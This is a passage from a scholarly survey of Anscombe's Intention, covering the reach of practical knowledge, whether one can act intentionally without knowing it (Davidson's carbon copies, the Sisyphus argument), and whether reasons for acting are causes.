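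This explains what is wrong with the leaves, but it also reintroduces efficient causes, since the shopper's knowledge now affects where his hand goes. Schwenkler leaves open whether a causal theory of action, which explains intentional action by the mental states that cause it, could accommodate this kind of guidance. Anscombe's remark in §48 doesn't exclude efficient causes either. She says that practical knowledge is more than a necessary condition of certain results, which is consistent with its influencing them.

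### How far does practical knowledge reach?

The most disputed passage about practical knowledge comes in §45. In Anscombe's example, she writes "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. If something had been wrong with the chalk, no words would have appeared. She adds, "And my knowledge would have been the same even if this had happened." Many readers have concluded that practical knowledge doesn't depend on what happens, and so must be knowledge of something less, such as what the agent intends or is trying to do, although Anscombe had already rejected limiting it to what is in the agent's mind in §29.

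Özaltun counts Richard Moran among the philosophers who accept only a modest version of Anscombe's claim. On Moran's view, as Özaltun presents it, the agent knows without observation only the description under which her action is intentional. An onlooker may see the pumping as clearly as the man at the pump does, but the man can say without looking which of its many true descriptions he is acting under. This explains how two people can know one event in different ways, without giving the man mysterious access to what happens at the far end of the pipe. But someone can know how an event should be described, if it is happening, without knowing that it is happening. Özaltun objects that such knowledge seems to have no bearing on the agent's power to bring anything about.

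Özaltun instead thinks that the sentence in §45 about her knowledge being the same belongs to an imaginary objector, whose voice Anscombe often writes in, as Wittgenstein did. A little later Anscombe mocks the idea as "a funny sort of knowledge", since what was supposedly known would not be the case. On this reading, if the chalk fails, she doesn't know that she is writing, because she isn't writing anything, not because she has misjudged anything. Frost (2018), in *A metaphysics for practical knowledge*, also denies that Anscombe makes practical knowledge independent of what the agent actually does.

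This fits "I do what happens" much better, and it fits Anscombe's statement that the man directing the building can say, first and foremost, what the house is like. But nothing in the text marks a change of speaker. There is also a philosophical difficulty. Suppose two men give identical orders for two identical houses, but one man's workers have gone home. Neither man can tell whose workers have left. Özaltun can say that only one of them is building a house, so only one of them knows what he is building. We say something similar when two people seem to see a cat but one of them is dreaming. But the person who sees the cat is connected to it through her eyes, and it is less clear what connects the successful builder to his house.

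Schwenkler thinks Anscombe went wrong here by making human agents too much like God. Aquinas's God creates the whole of a thing, whereas people work with existing material that may not respond as they intend. Suppose the man at the pump has heard that the pipe often breaks, and has a gauge that shows how much poison is in the cistern. He sees the level rising and so knows that he is replenishing the supply. According to Schwenkler, this knowledge rests on perception but is still practical, because the man uses it to keep his action on course.

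Anscombe would say that the man at the pump has two kinds of knowledge. In §48 she distinguishes the account an agent could give of what he is doing without appealing to observation from the account of what is happening to his material, which is always speculative. This distinction fits a woman writing with her eyes shut better than it fits the man. If we asked him whether he was filling the cistern, he might honestly say that he hoped so, and then look at the display. Either observation can be part of how he knows what he is doing, as Schwenkler believes, or on that occasion he doesn't have practical knowledge that he is filling the cistern.

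Schwenkler's reading requires him to give up Anscombe's claim that people always know their intentional actions without observation. He also accepts that people sometimes act intentionally without knowing it. He still holds that practical knowledge is non-observational in the sense that an agent who relies on her eyes is not merely receiving information about what happens. This claim is true but much weaker than Anscombe's.

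### Intention, capacity and skill

Anscombe says that practical knowledge is the cause of what it understands, and that when it doesn't match what happens, the mistake is in the performance. Campbell tries to explain both features by suggesting that practical knowledge involves intention, where ordinary knowledge involves belief. If the painter believes that the wall is yellow and it turns out to be white, he should change his belief. If he intends to paint it yellow and finds that he is painting it white, he can keep his intention and change the tin. Campbell's suggestion explains both features, which the shopping list alone does not.

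It is harder to see why an intention should count as knowledge, even when the agent carries it out. When the painter says "I'm painting the wall yellow", other people can learn from him what colour the wall will be, just as they learn from people who state their beliefs. Eric Marcus held that to say "I am painting" is simply to represent painting as the thing to do. Schwenkler raises a related objection, that the same words can answer "Is anyone painting around here?" and so must also describe what is going on. Campbell can agree that they describe it and still deny that the painter needs a belief to say them. But she then has to explain how a state that isn't a belief can let him describe what is going on and inform other people, as a belief would.

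Marcus (2018), in *Practical Knowledge as Knowledge of a Normative Judgment*, defends the view that an action is itself a judgment about what to do. He considers the objections that people seem to know their actions partly by perception, and that they also know what they have already done, though neither kind of knowledge seems to be part of knowing one's own judgment. He argues that these objections fail. The view brings the agent's knowledge and her action as close together as they could be. Its weak point is the gap that Schwenkler notices between deciding well and succeeding. The woman who presses Button B correctly judged that she should press Button A, but her finger went to the wrong place.

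Frost finds an implicit picture of the mind as capacities and their exercises in Anscombe's account of mistakes in performance. A pianist who hits a wrong note has exercised her ability to play, though badly, while a cat that walks along the keys has not made a mistake. If practical knowledge belongs to such a capacity, we can understand a slip without supposing that the agent still knew something when she slipped. Frost thinks this knowledge shares features with both knowing how to do something and knowing that something is so, but deserves its own category. The proposal preserves what is unusual about Anscombe's examples, but a new category doesn't by itself explain how the pianist knows, when all goes well, that she is playing the right notes.

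Skill may help explain this. In §48 Anscombe says that intentional action always presupposes "knowing one's way about" in the matters concerned, and that people exercise this knowledge in what they do. Someone who has written for years can say with her eyes closed what is appearing on the blackboard, but a child learning her letters has to look. The writer's skill both produces the words and entitles her to say what they are. This gives practical knowledge an influence on what happens that the leaves' thoughts lacked, and it suggests why the knowledge can extend beyond the body to a boat or a wall.

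Practical knowledge differs from skill because it concerns what someone is doing now, while a skill is general and lasting. A writer keeps her skill when she is asleep, and she may know how to write on a blackboard without knowing that her chalk is leaving a mark. Many skills also depend on the senses throughout. A good driver keeps to her side of the road by watching it, and if she shut her eyes she would soon not know where she was driving.

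## Can someone act intentionally without knowing it?

Anscombe holds that anyone who does something intentionally knows that she is doing it, under the same description. Whether she must also know her reason is a separate question. Suppose a woman is writing on a blackboard with her eyes shut and doesn't know whether her chalk is leaving a mark. If the words she means to write are in fact appearing, it seems natural to say that she is writing them intentionally, but on Anscombe's account she can't be. According to Piñeros Glasscock, in *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity*, philosophers of action rejected Anscombe's knowledge condition almost unanimously for many years, largely because of an example of Davidson's.

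### Ten carbon copies

People used to copy a letter as they wrote it by putting carbon paper between several sheets and pressing hard. Davidson imagines a man trying to make ten legible copies this way. The man doubts that the impression is reaching the bottom sheet, but it is. Davidson says the man is certainly making ten copies intentionally, although he doesn't know, or even confidently believe, that he is.

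Suppose someone who can see the bottom sheet asks him why he is making ten copies. "Am I? Good," he says. "There are ten people on the committee." Like the gardener with the grass killer, he didn't know he was doing what he was asked about. But the gardener had no wish to kill his grass, whereas this man wanted exactly ten copies and can say why.

Setiya gives an example with a much simpler action. A man recovering from paralysis isn't sure whether he can clench his fist. He tries to do it behind his back, under an anaesthetic, so he can neither see nor feel his hand. His hand closes, and he seems to be clenching his fist intentionally, though he may not believe that he is clenching it at all. This is awkward for Anscombe because the anaesthetic has removed even his knowledge of the position of his limbs, her standard example of knowledge without observation.

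Sarah Paul's example of a driver who signals left out of habit, without realising it, is easier to answer. Anscombe's defenders can say that the driver knows she is signalling but isn't thinking about it. If she could find out only by looking at the dashboard, they can say she isn't signalling intentionally. If someone asked why she was signalling, she would probably say "Was I?" and have no reason to offer, which is how people refuse the question "Why?".

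### Is he only trying?

Gilbert Harman and Velleman would say that a man who doubts whether he can make ten copies intends only to try. He knows that he is trying, so he knows what he intends to be doing. But if the bottom four sheets turn out blank, he will be annoyed, and will make four more copies if he has time. If he had intended only to try, he would have done everything he intended and could stop, satisfied. Anscombe used this kind of reaction in §27 to find out what the man at the pump intended, and here it shows that the copier intended to make ten copies.

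Forgetful people are also a problem for the reply. Setiya mentions someone who intends to post some bills on the way to work but knows he may forget, so he can't be sure he will even try.

Michael Thompson gave a more promising reply in 2011, based on the progressive, the verb form in "she is crossing the road". That sentence can be true even if a car hits the woman as she steps off the kerb and she never crosses. Philosophers call this the openness of the progressive. Likewise, "he is making ten copies" can be true, and the man can know it, before anyone knows whether he will succeed.

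Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, explains the reply by telling Davidson's story in two ways. In the more ordinary version, the man writes, checks the sheets, and repeats this for any that are blank. He is making ten copies the whole time, and he knows it, whether or not the writing is reaching the bottom sheet. Will Small, who defends the same reply, points out that a blank tenth sheet would show the man only that he hasn't finished. This seems right, and if we read Davidson's example this way, it doesn't count against Anscombe.

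In the other version, the man has only one chance. Thompson and Small accept that he then doesn't know he is making ten copies, but they deny that he makes them intentionally, even if all ten come out. Thompson compares him to someone who buys a lottery ticket to win and wins. We wouldn't say the winner won intentionally, in the sense that interests Anscombe.

Kirley objects that this confuses a surprising success with a fluke. The lottery winner has no ability to win lotteries, while the copier who succeeds has shown that he can press hard enough for ten sheets, and he could do it again. A fluke need not be surprising. Suppose you choose a number from one to six, roll a die, and win unless your number comes up. You will probably win, but not intentionally. And a dancer who expects to bungle a difficult move at her recital may surprise herself by intentionally performing it perfectly.

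Skilled actions that succeed only about half the time create a similar problem. Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, argue from such cases that every version of the knowledge condition is false. Kirley doubts some of their sporting examples, because a player who has to guess what an opponent will do may succeed partly by luck. A basketball free throw avoids this objection because no opponent contests it. A player who makes half her free throws doesn't know as she throws that this one will go in, but if it does, she seems to have scored intentionally.

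The openness of "is doing" doesn't help with these cases, because it applies only to actions that are already under way. Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis show this in *Essentially Intentional Action* with an example from Schwenkler. A woman is pumping water to refill her house's supply. Her landlord has told her that the pump works, but he often lies. This time he has told the truth, and water flows into the tank as she pumps. She is replenishing the supply, apparently intentionally. But she doesn't know that the pump works, and if it were broken, she wouldn't even have begun to replenish the supply. The same is true of the man with the anaesthetised hand. If his nerves hadn't recovered, he wouldn't be clenching it at all.

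### More confidence, or another description

Setiya's own response to the fist example is that belief comes in degrees. Before the patient decides to clench his fist, he thinks it very unlikely that his hand is about to close. Once he decides, he may think the chances are about even. On this view, someone who forms an intention need not know or believe that she will carry it out, but she becomes more confident that she will than she would otherwise be.

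This is plausible about the patient, but an even chance is far from knowledge. A rise in confidence also doesn't distinguish what people do intentionally from what they don't. When Bratman's runner decides to run the marathon, he becomes more confident both that he will finish it and that he will wear down his favourite shoes.

Davidson required only that the agent know what he is doing under *some* description. The copier knows that he is writing and pressing hard, and the patient knows at least that he is trying to clench his fist, so Davidson could accept both examples. Anscombe cannot adopt his requirement so easily, because she uses the agent's knowledge to decide which descriptions of an action are intentional. The man who saws Smith's plank knows that he is sawing a plank, but not that it is Smith's. Anscombe concludes that he isn't sawing Smith's plank intentionally. She couldn't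 conclude this if knowing one description were enough. The man at the pump knows that he is moving his arm, so he would also meet the requirement for contracting his muscles and casting the shadow.

The weaker requirement might still separate people who are acting from people who are asleep, but even this is uncertain. Piñeros Glasscock warns that the requirement becomes trivial unless there is a limit on which descriptions count. Anyone can know any event under the description "something is happening".

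Beddor and Pavese, in *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*, suggest a compromise for anyone who thinks Davidson was right about the copier. The agent must know, through exercising his knowledge of how to achieve his end, that he is doing something that is a possible means to it. The copier knows that he is pressing hard, which is a possible means of making ten copies. Buying a ticket is also a possible means of winning a lottery, but the lottery winner doesn't win intentionally, because he doesn't know how to win. The lottery case therefore depends on the agent's skill, whereas on Anscombe's account it would have depended on what he knows he is doing.

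### Sisyphus and the mop

A defender of Anscombe can dismiss these examples as marginal, since a good general theory may overrule our intuitions about a few odd cases. Piñeros Glasscock therefore attacked the knowledge condition in 2020 with an argument that doesn't rely on such intuitions. He adapted it from Timothy Williamson's argument that people can feel cold without being in a position to know it.

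In his story, Hades orders Sisyphus to mop the floors of the Underworld with river water. The water is clean at noon but gradually gets dirtier, and by midnight it is much filthier than the floors. Hades will punish Sisyphus if he stops while the water is still clean enough or carries on when it isn't, so Sisyphus pays close attention all day. At noon he is cleaning the floors intentionally and knows it. If he is still mopping at midnight to defy Hades, he knows that he is making the floors dirtier.

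We can divide the twelve hours into milliseconds. According to the knowledge condition, whenever Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors, he knows that he is. Piñeros Glasscock adds a principle he calls a margin for error: if Sisyphus knows at one moment that he is cleaning the floors, he is still cleaning them a millisecond later. He can't tell one millisecond from the next, so if the water became too dirty immediately afterwards, his belief would have been true only by luck. Philosophers often illustrate this kind of luck with a traveller in a countryside full of fake barns. If he happens to point at the only real one and says "That's a barn," he is right but doesn't know that it's a barn.

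Beddor and Pavese set out the argument in steps, writing "intentionally" into the margin for error as well:

1. At noon, Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors.
2. By the knowledge condition, he knows at noon that he is intentionally cleaning them.
3. By the margin for error, he is intentionally cleaning them a millisecond after noon.
4. By the knowledge condition, he knows this too.
5. After about 43 million repetitions, he is intentionally cleaning the floors at midnight.

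But at midnight he isn't cleaning them at all. Piñeros Glasscock concludes that the knowledge condition is false.

This resembles the old puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing a single grain never seems to turn the heap into something else. But the margin for error allows a millisecond to make a difference. There may be a last moment at which Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floors, provided that he doesn't know it at that moment. The contradiction arises only if we add that whenever he is intentionally cleaning them, he knows that he is.

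The openness of "is doing" doesn't help Anscombe here, since nobody can be cleaning a floor with filth, whatever she intends, just as nobody can be crossing a road in a desert with no road for miles. Antonia Peacocke raised a different doubt in her *comment on action and luminosity* (Blog of the APA, 2018). Williamson's argument depends on the idea that finding out whether something is so doesn't affect whether it is so. This may not hold for action, since paying attention to what one is doing may help one do it. Piñeros Glasscock answers this by stipulating that Sisyphus concentrates equally hard throughout.

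A defender might also appeal to Anscombe's statement that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". Sisyphus decides when to stop cleaning, so perhaps he can tell the last moment of cleaning from the next by his own decision. Piñeros Glasscock replies with Anscombe's example of the man who directs a building project purely by giving orders. Suppose the electrician obeys him perfectly but all the other workers ignore him. He rightly believes the electrician is doing the wiring, but only because he happened to give that order to the one obedient worker. He decides what the orders are but not whether anyone obeys them, just as Sisyphus doesn't decide how dirty the water is. This seems a good reply, since people who act on the world always depend on conditions they don't decide.

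Piñeros Glasscock thinks that similar arguments defeat the weaker principles too. Someone whose finger is being slowly paralysed by a drug may stop knowing that she is moving it, and there may be no more basic description of what she is doing. In response to the objection that she at least knows she is trying, he describes an exhausted woman who has agreed to keep moving her finger as she falls asleep. Her effort gradually fades into an idle wish, and at some point she is still trying but doesn't know it.

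Some philosophers, including Selim Berker, reject the margin for error as too strong a requirement on knowledge. Even if it is correct, it shows only that knowledge fails near a boundary, as when the water is almost too dirty to clean with, and not that people often act intentionally without knowing it. Most of us would have thought that people can always know whether they feel cold. If Williamson is right that they can't, Anscombe's claim about action fails in the same way.

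### Cleaning, but not intentionally

Beddor and Pavese accept the argument against the knowledge condition as Piñeros Glasscock states it, but propose a weaker condition. Someone who intentionally cleans the floors must know that she is cleaning them, but she doesn't need to know that she is doing so *intentionally*. Sisyphus knows at noon that he is cleaning the floors, so he is still cleaning them a millisecond later. But it doesn't follow that he is still cleaning them intentionally, so we can't apply the weaker condition again to continue the argument.

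As a result, there must be a time near the end when Sisyphus is still cleaning the floors, but not intentionally, because he no longer knows that he is cleaning them. This is hard to accept, because he is mopping in the same way and with the same aim, and if we asked him why he was cleaning the floors, he would give the same reason as before.

Beddor and Pavese think the weaker condition is worth having because it explains when people control what they do. In one of their examples, the goddess Artemis shoots at a papier-mâché statue that she mistakes for a deer. The arrow goes through it and hits a real deer behind it. She believes with good reason that she is shooting a deer, and she is, but she doesn't do it intentionally. Beddor and Pavese say this is because she doesn't know she is shooting one.

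Kirley describes a similar case in which the agent has control but lacks knowledge. In a region full of toy guns, someone unknowingly picks up one of the few real ones, and months later he shoots at a target and hits it. He seems to have hit it intentionally, even though he didn't know the gun was real. He was lucky to pick up a real gun, whereas Artemis was lucky in how her arrow reached the deer, and only her kind of luck seems to matter to whether an act is intentional.

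The weaker condition also conflicts with Anscombe's claim in §47 that people can do some things, such as greeting and marrying, only intentionally. Beddor and Pavese imagine that Diogenes has the job of greeting souls as they leave the ferry to the Underworld, one a minute from nine in the morning. He gets tired, his greetings become steadily feebler, and he doesn't greet the midnight arrival at all. If every greeting is intentional, then whenever Diogenes greets someone, he knows that he is doing so. Repeating the reasoning about Sisyphus for each soul then leads to the false conclusion that he greets the midnight arrival.

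Beddor and Pavese avoid the problem by denying that any kind of action is always intentional. In their example, Glen visits a country where waving the right hand is a greeting and waving the left is an insult. A mischievous taxi driver tells him the opposite. Glen means to wave his left hand at an acquaintance, but he mixes up left and right and waves his right. They say he has greeted her, but only by accident.

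Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis make the opposite choice. They accept that some actions are always intentional and reject even the weaker knowledge condition. They argue that someone who is walking intentionally is also intentionally walking intentionally, because it makes no sense to say that she is doing one but not the other. So if lying is intentionally saying something false, every lie is intentional. Piñeros Glasscock has also replied to Beddor and Pavese in "Are We Agentially Luminous?". According to its abstract on PhilPeople, he now thinks his argument doesn't need any actions that are always intentional.

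### Working out what one is doing

People may usually know what they are doing because they infer it. H. P. Grice argued in 1971 that if we could form beliefs about our actions simply by deciding to act, without enough evidence, this would be "licensed wishful thinking". He thought that an agent infers what she is doing from the state of her will and what she knows about her abilities. Sarah Paul defended a similar view in 2009. If I intend to switch off the light, and I know that I can generally do so when I intend to, I can conclude without looking that I am switching it off.

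This explains the difficult cases easily. The copier knows what he intends but not whether he is able to do it, so he can't conclude that he is doing it. But the view is a rival to Anscombe's, because what she calls knowledge without observation excludes inference as well as perception. It also makes the agent rather like a spectator with unusually good information, since anyone else who knew her intentions and abilities could make the same inference. Piñeros Glasscock argues in "Alienation or regress", a paper on PhilPeople, that Paul's view faces a dilemma between alienation and regress.

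Grice and Paul can at least explain mistakes in performance, such as a woman pressing Button B when she intends to press Button A. On their view, her intention sets the standard for her action, and she has an ordinary belief about what is happening. Her action doesn't match her intention and her belief is false, so she should correct both the action and the belief.

Setiya agrees with Anscombe that people can know what they are doing without inferring it. He thinks beliefs normally need prior evidence, but someone who knows how to do something may sometimes believe she is doing it simply in intending to do it. Her know-how explains why we can credit her when the belief turns out true. It also distinguishes her from someone who convinces himself, without evidence, that he can leap a great chasm, in the hope that the belief will get him across.

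Another of Kirley's examples raises a difficulty for Setiya. Michelle hasn't practised the *Moonlight Sonata* for a long time, and she sits down to find out whether she still knows how to play it. She does, and she plays it intentionally. But her know-how doesn't seem to entitle her to believe, as she reaches for a hard chord, that she is playing it correctly. She may reasonably expect to hear a wrong note. A deaf pianist in her position might play just as skilfully and not know it until a friend had listened to a recording and told her. So know-how can make a success intentional without giving the agent knowledge of it.

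Other philosophers hold that we are entitled to certain beliefs about our own actions without evidence, an idea they borrow from accounts of how we know our own minds. Lam (2026) argues in *Dialectic Delicacies in Arguing for Agential Knowledge* that the main argument for this entitlement neither proves that we have it nor explains how it arises.

### Giving up the strict requirement

In his guide to *Intention*, Schwenkler concludes that doing something intentionally does not strictly require knowing that one is doing it. The case of the woman at the pump in the dark supports him. She has a reason for replenishing the supply, knows how to do it, and is doing it in the ordinary way. Because her landlord is untrustworthy, however, she does not know that she is replenishing it.

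Knowledge may still normally accompany intentional action. Piñeros Glasscock suggests that the function of the will is to produce practical knowledge, as the function of perception is to give us knowledge of our surroundings. Perception doesn't always give us that knowledge, since the traveller among the fake barns sees a real barn without knowing that it is one. Beddor and Pavese object that this doesn't tell us which actions are intentional when the agent lacks knowledge. In their example, Fred has to shut down a nuclear reactor with a ten-digit code he doesn't know. He types ten digits at random and happens to get it right. Fred and the copier both lack knowledge, but only the copier seems to succeed intentionally. Kirley can explain the difference by saying that the copier knows how to make copies and Fred doesn't know how to enter the code.

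If Schwenkler is right, Anscombe has to change what she says about refusing the question "Why?". The gardener can refuse it by saying "I was not aware I was doing that", because he wasn't trying to kill the grass. The copier could truthfully say the same, but he was trying to make ten copies, and the question still applies to him. We could therefore say that an agent can refuse the question on grounds of ignorance only if he wasn't trying to do what he is asked about. But trying to do something is very close to intending to do it, and Anscombe wanted to use the question to explain what intention is.

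## Are reasons for acting causes of action?

The man with the carbon paper may not know that he is making ten copies, but he can tell us why he wants ten. On Anscombe's view, his answer doesn't report what produced his action. Davidson argued that it must, in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the opening essay of his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Many philosophers at the time were convinced that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they denied that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" gave a cause of his kneeling. Davidson overturned that consensus, and most philosophers of action have since accepted some causal theory of action.

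### Two reasons for driving to Hereford

For Davidson, a reason for acting consists of a "pro attitude", which is a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, and a belief that the action is of that kind. If I flip a switch because I want to turn on the light, my reason consists of that want and my belief that flipping the switch will turn on the light. I may also alert a prowler by flipping the switch, but this want and belief give me no reason for alerting him. Davidson therefore agrees with Anscombe that an action is done for a reason only under certain descriptions of it. He counts both moral principles and passing urges as pro attitudes. He also allows that a man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing, though Anscombe would ask what the man finds desirable about drinking it.

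Suppose that the farmer on his way to buy a Jersey has a sister in Hereford. He would like to see her, and he knows that driving to Hereford would take him to her. So he has two reasons for driving there, but he is going only for the cow and won't call on his sister. As Davidson points out, a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. The wish to see his sister would make sense of the drive just as well as the wish for a Jersey. According to Davidson, the farmer is acting on the wish for a Jersey because only that wish, together with the belief that goes with it, caused him to drive there.

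This is an inference to the best explanation, as Kietzmann (2022) points out in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*. Davidson challenges his opponents to find a better answer rather than proving that no other answer is possible, and he spends much of the essay rebutting their objections to his own.

A. I. Melden had argued that we explain why a driver raised his arm by redescribing what he did as signalling. Davidson agrees that giving a reason redescribes the action, but replies that we often redescribe things by mentioning their causes, as when we call someone's injury a burn. Others objected that causes require laws, and no law connects wanting a Jersey cow with driving to market. Davidson imagines that a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law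 about events reported on those pages, but the hurricane still caused the catastrophe. He thinks some law must cover the two events, though it may describe them in quite different terms. The law that covers a reason and an action may be neurological.

Davidson also considers the objection that people know their own reasons without observation, but no one knows a cause that way. Anscombe could not have used this objection, since she thinks that the man who jumped at the crocodile knows without observation what made him jump. Davidson's replies are good, but they show only that reasons could be causes. To show that they are causes, he relies on the lack of a better answer to the question about the farmer.

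### What the farmer's "because" tells us

In §12 of *Intention*, Anscombe says that motives may explain actions without causing them. People do say that a man's love of truth "caused" him to do something, but she thinks this only interprets what he did, and means that he did it "in that he loved the truth". Similarly, when the farmer says that he is driving to Hereford because he is going to buy a Jersey, he is giving the purpose of the drive. From this we can tell what he will do when he arrives and what would make him turn back, but not what prompted him to go, which may have been a remark at breakfast about the thin milk.

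Anscombe returned to the subject in "The Causation of Action" (1983), where she denied that carrying out an intention is "a causal relation between act and intention". Singh explains that she was rejecting the idea that an action counts as done for the sake of something because a state of desire produced it. She imagines an opponent who insists that something in the agent's mind must have "suffused" the action and made it intentional. If this was a separate experience that caused the action, she argues, we should be able to identify it apart from the action and then find that it has this effect. But she thinks we can say what makes an action intentional only by describing the intentional action itself, and that what we identify this way is not its cause.

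Davidson can question the last step. The phrase "whatever started the fire" identifies something only by mentioning the fire, but that thing still started the fire. The farmer may also have intended since last night to buy a Jersey, before he did anything about it, so his intention does seem distinct from the drive.

Readers disagree about how strictly Anscombe separated reasons from causes. Singh quotes Rosalind Hursthouse, who wrote in 2000 that *Intention* is "totally opposed to any causal account" of intentional action. Browne (2018), in *Acting for a Reason*, doubts that Anscombe was committed to so strict a separation. §15 gives Browne some support. There a guest hangs up his hat because his host told him to, and Anscombe allows that the host's words might be either a reason or a cause. The 1983 essay is much harder to read this way, though even there she needn't deny that the farmer's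 wish for a cow has effects. Singh takes her to hold that if a reason did happen to cause an action, this would have nothing to do with what made it a reason.

### The nervous thief

Setiya explains causal deviance, in which a mental state causes the right movement in the wrong way, with a case like this. A thief has agreed to signal to his confederate by shaking. He decides to shake, and the decision makes him so nervous that he starts to tremble before he can shake deliberately. He wanted to shake and believed that shaking would give the signal, and this want and belief caused him to shake. Yet he isn't shaking intentionally, and if his confederate asks him afterwards why he was shaking, he can only say that it was nerves. Acting for a reason must therefore take more than being caused to move by such a want and belief.

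Davidson published a similar example in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do this. These thoughts so unnerve him that his hand loosens. Browne compares him with a climber who has the same thoughts and lets go on purpose. We can say of either man that he loosened his hold because he wanted to be rid of the weight and danger and knew that this would do it, but this explanation gives a reason for acting only if he chose to let go.

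Some cases of deviance are easier to handle. When Artemis hit the deer behind the papier-mâché statue, events went off course after she had shot. Davidson discusses David Armstrong's suggestion that events must roughly follow the course the agent had reasoned out, which they didn't in her case. The suggestion doesn't help with the thief, who had not reasoned out any steps between deciding to shake and shaking. Adding another mental state doesn't help either. Even if the climber's thoughts caused him to want to loosen his hold, Davidson says, we would still have to ask how that want caused him to loosen it, and it too could have done so by making him nervous.

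Davidson despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if the agent is to act on them. In 1978 he offered what he called an "incomplete and unsatisfactory" account, on which the attitudes must cause the action "in the right way". He admitted in a note that in 1963 he had expected to be able to define the right way without circularity. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, thinks Davidson was right to give up, and that trying to specify the right way is harmful as well as hopeless.

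Anscombe drew a stronger conclusion in a 1989 essay. She agreed with Davidson that having a reason isn't enough, since the reason must also "operate as my reason". But she argued that whatever causal connection we found, we could still ask whether the agent had acted for the sake of the end. She concluded that any causal connection we could recognise would be a wrong one.

The thief and the climber show only that a reason can cause a movement even when the person isn't acting on that reason. This doesn't refute Davidson's claim that reasons are causes. To do that, we would need an example of someone who acts on a reason that plays no part in causing what he does. The examples are a much more serious problem for philosophers who hope to define acting for a reason in terms of causes, because they must explain what "in the right way" means.

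### Keeping the movement on course

The causal theorists Setiya and Irving Thalberg suggest that an intention can cause an action by sustaining it while it goes on, as a flame keeps a pan of water boiling. This is a good answer to the objection that causes come before their effects, but people often wave without having intended to beforehand. However, it doesn't rule out the case of the thief whose intention to signal makes him so nervous that he trembles. He may tremble for exactly as long as he intends to signal, and calm down once he gives up the idea. His intention then sustains the trembling, but he still isn't trembling intentionally.

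Guidance seems more promising. Someone who shakes on purpose can stop when his confederate nods, or shake harder if nobody has noticed, but the nervous thief can do neither. Harry Frankfurt made guidance central to action in "The Problem of Action" (1978). In his example, a driver coasting downhill may be content with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but he is guiding the car if he is ready and able to intervene. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* presents this idea as an alternative to causal theories. But several causal theorists, including Setiya and Alfred Mele, have used guidance to specify the right kind of causation. This is not circular, because guidance also occurs where nobody is acting intentionally, as when the pupil of the eye adjusts to light.

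This explains very well what is wrong with the thief's trembling, but it has difficulty with a changed version of the story. In this version, whenever the thief means to shake harder, the thought frightens him more and he shakes harder, and whenever he means to stop, he feels relieved and stops. His trembling now follows his intention as closely as a pupil responds to light, but it still seems to be something that happens to him. A causal theorist might say he is controlling his body in an odd way, like an actor who thinks of something sad in order to cry, but the actor uses the thought as a means, and the thief isn't using his fear for anything. We could exclude him by requiring that the guidance come from his ability to move at will, but that is an ability to do things intentionally, which is what the theory was meant to explain. Some recent causal theorists appeal to dispositions instead,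 but Singh thinks Davidson's successors have struggled to find a satisfying solution.

### Facts or mental states?

Davidson's opponents might begin by denying that reasons are mental states. On Singh's reading of Anscombe, a reason is a consideration that makes sense of the action from the agent's point of view. If I wave to get your attention, my reason is that waving will get it, not my belief that it will. This agrees with Anscombe's view that "I want a Jersey" is not among the farmer's premises.

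Browne reports a related argument by Jonathan Dancy, who thinks an account of reasons must allow that people can act for good reasons. The fact that a signpost at a crossroads points left can make it right to turn left. But if the reasons for which people act were always mental states, nobody could turn left for the reason that made it right.

Mistakes are a problem for this view. Suppose the sign points right, but a walker misreads it and turns left. The fact that the sign points left can't explain her turn, because there is no such fact. We would say that she turned left because she *thought* the sign pointed that way, and Davidson can explain every other case the same way. Singh's reading handles mistakes better than the view that reasons are facts, since what someone believes can be her reason whether or not it is true. It is then natural to say that the walker's believing that the sign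 points left helps to explain what she did, but is not her reason for doing it. This seems right about revenge too. The woman who let down her neighbour's tyres did it to avenge her apple tree, not because she saw something about her own state of mind as calling for revenge.

However, the farmer's case is just as puzzling if reasons are considerations. He knows that there are Jerseys for sale in Hereford and that his sister lives there, and either fact would make sense of the drive. Singh notes that philosophers who deny that reasons are mental states often still think that reasons explain actions causally. So Anscombe's side still has to explain what makes the Jerseys, and not the sister, his reason for driving there.

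### A cow in the morning and tea in the afternoon

Kietzmann answers by appealing to practical knowledge. The reason someone acts on is the one she knows, in acting, to be her reason. The farmer knows that he is driving to Hereford to buy a Jersey. He also knows that his sister lives there, but he doesn't know this as his reason for going, because he isn't going there to see her.

The words "as her reason" matter because people know many things about their actions that are not their reasons for acting. Singh mentions that Sarah Paul has raised a problem for non-causal accounts that resembles causal deviance. It might arise with the regular pumper, who knows that he is poisoning the household, though that is not his reason for pumping. If the answer to Davidson is that the farmer knows which consideration is his reason, we can still ask what exactly he knows.

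Kietzmann also sees a difficulty about self-deception. Adrian gives money to his friend Betty and sincerely thinks he is doing it to help her, but his real motive is to appear generous. Kietzmann turns to the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who held that a person's real reason is the one that best fits his action, his character and the rest of his life. Von Wright thought that causes were superfluous, since we don't look for them when we decide why someone acted. This argument isn't convincing as it stands, because a doctor may diagnose measles by how well it fits the patient's symptoms, and the diagnosis still identifies their cause. Davidson can likewise treat a good fit as evidence of which motive caused Adrian's action. Von Wright denied that there was any further fact beyond the fit, which is hard to believe if two accounts of Adrian's motive fit his life equally well.

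In *Life and Action* (2008), Michael Thompson starts from explanations such as "I'm breaking eggs because I'm making an omelette", which explain one action by a larger one already in progress. They don't rely on what the agent would say about himself. Thompson calls them "naive", and he calls explanations "sophisticated" if they cite a want, as in "because I want to make an omelette". Most causal theorists treat the sophisticated explanation as basic. Thompson disagrees because he thinks that someone who intends to make an omelette is already on the way to making one, even if he has barely begun. Anscombe's A–D order consists of naive explanations, since the man at the pump is moving his arm because he is pumping, and so on.

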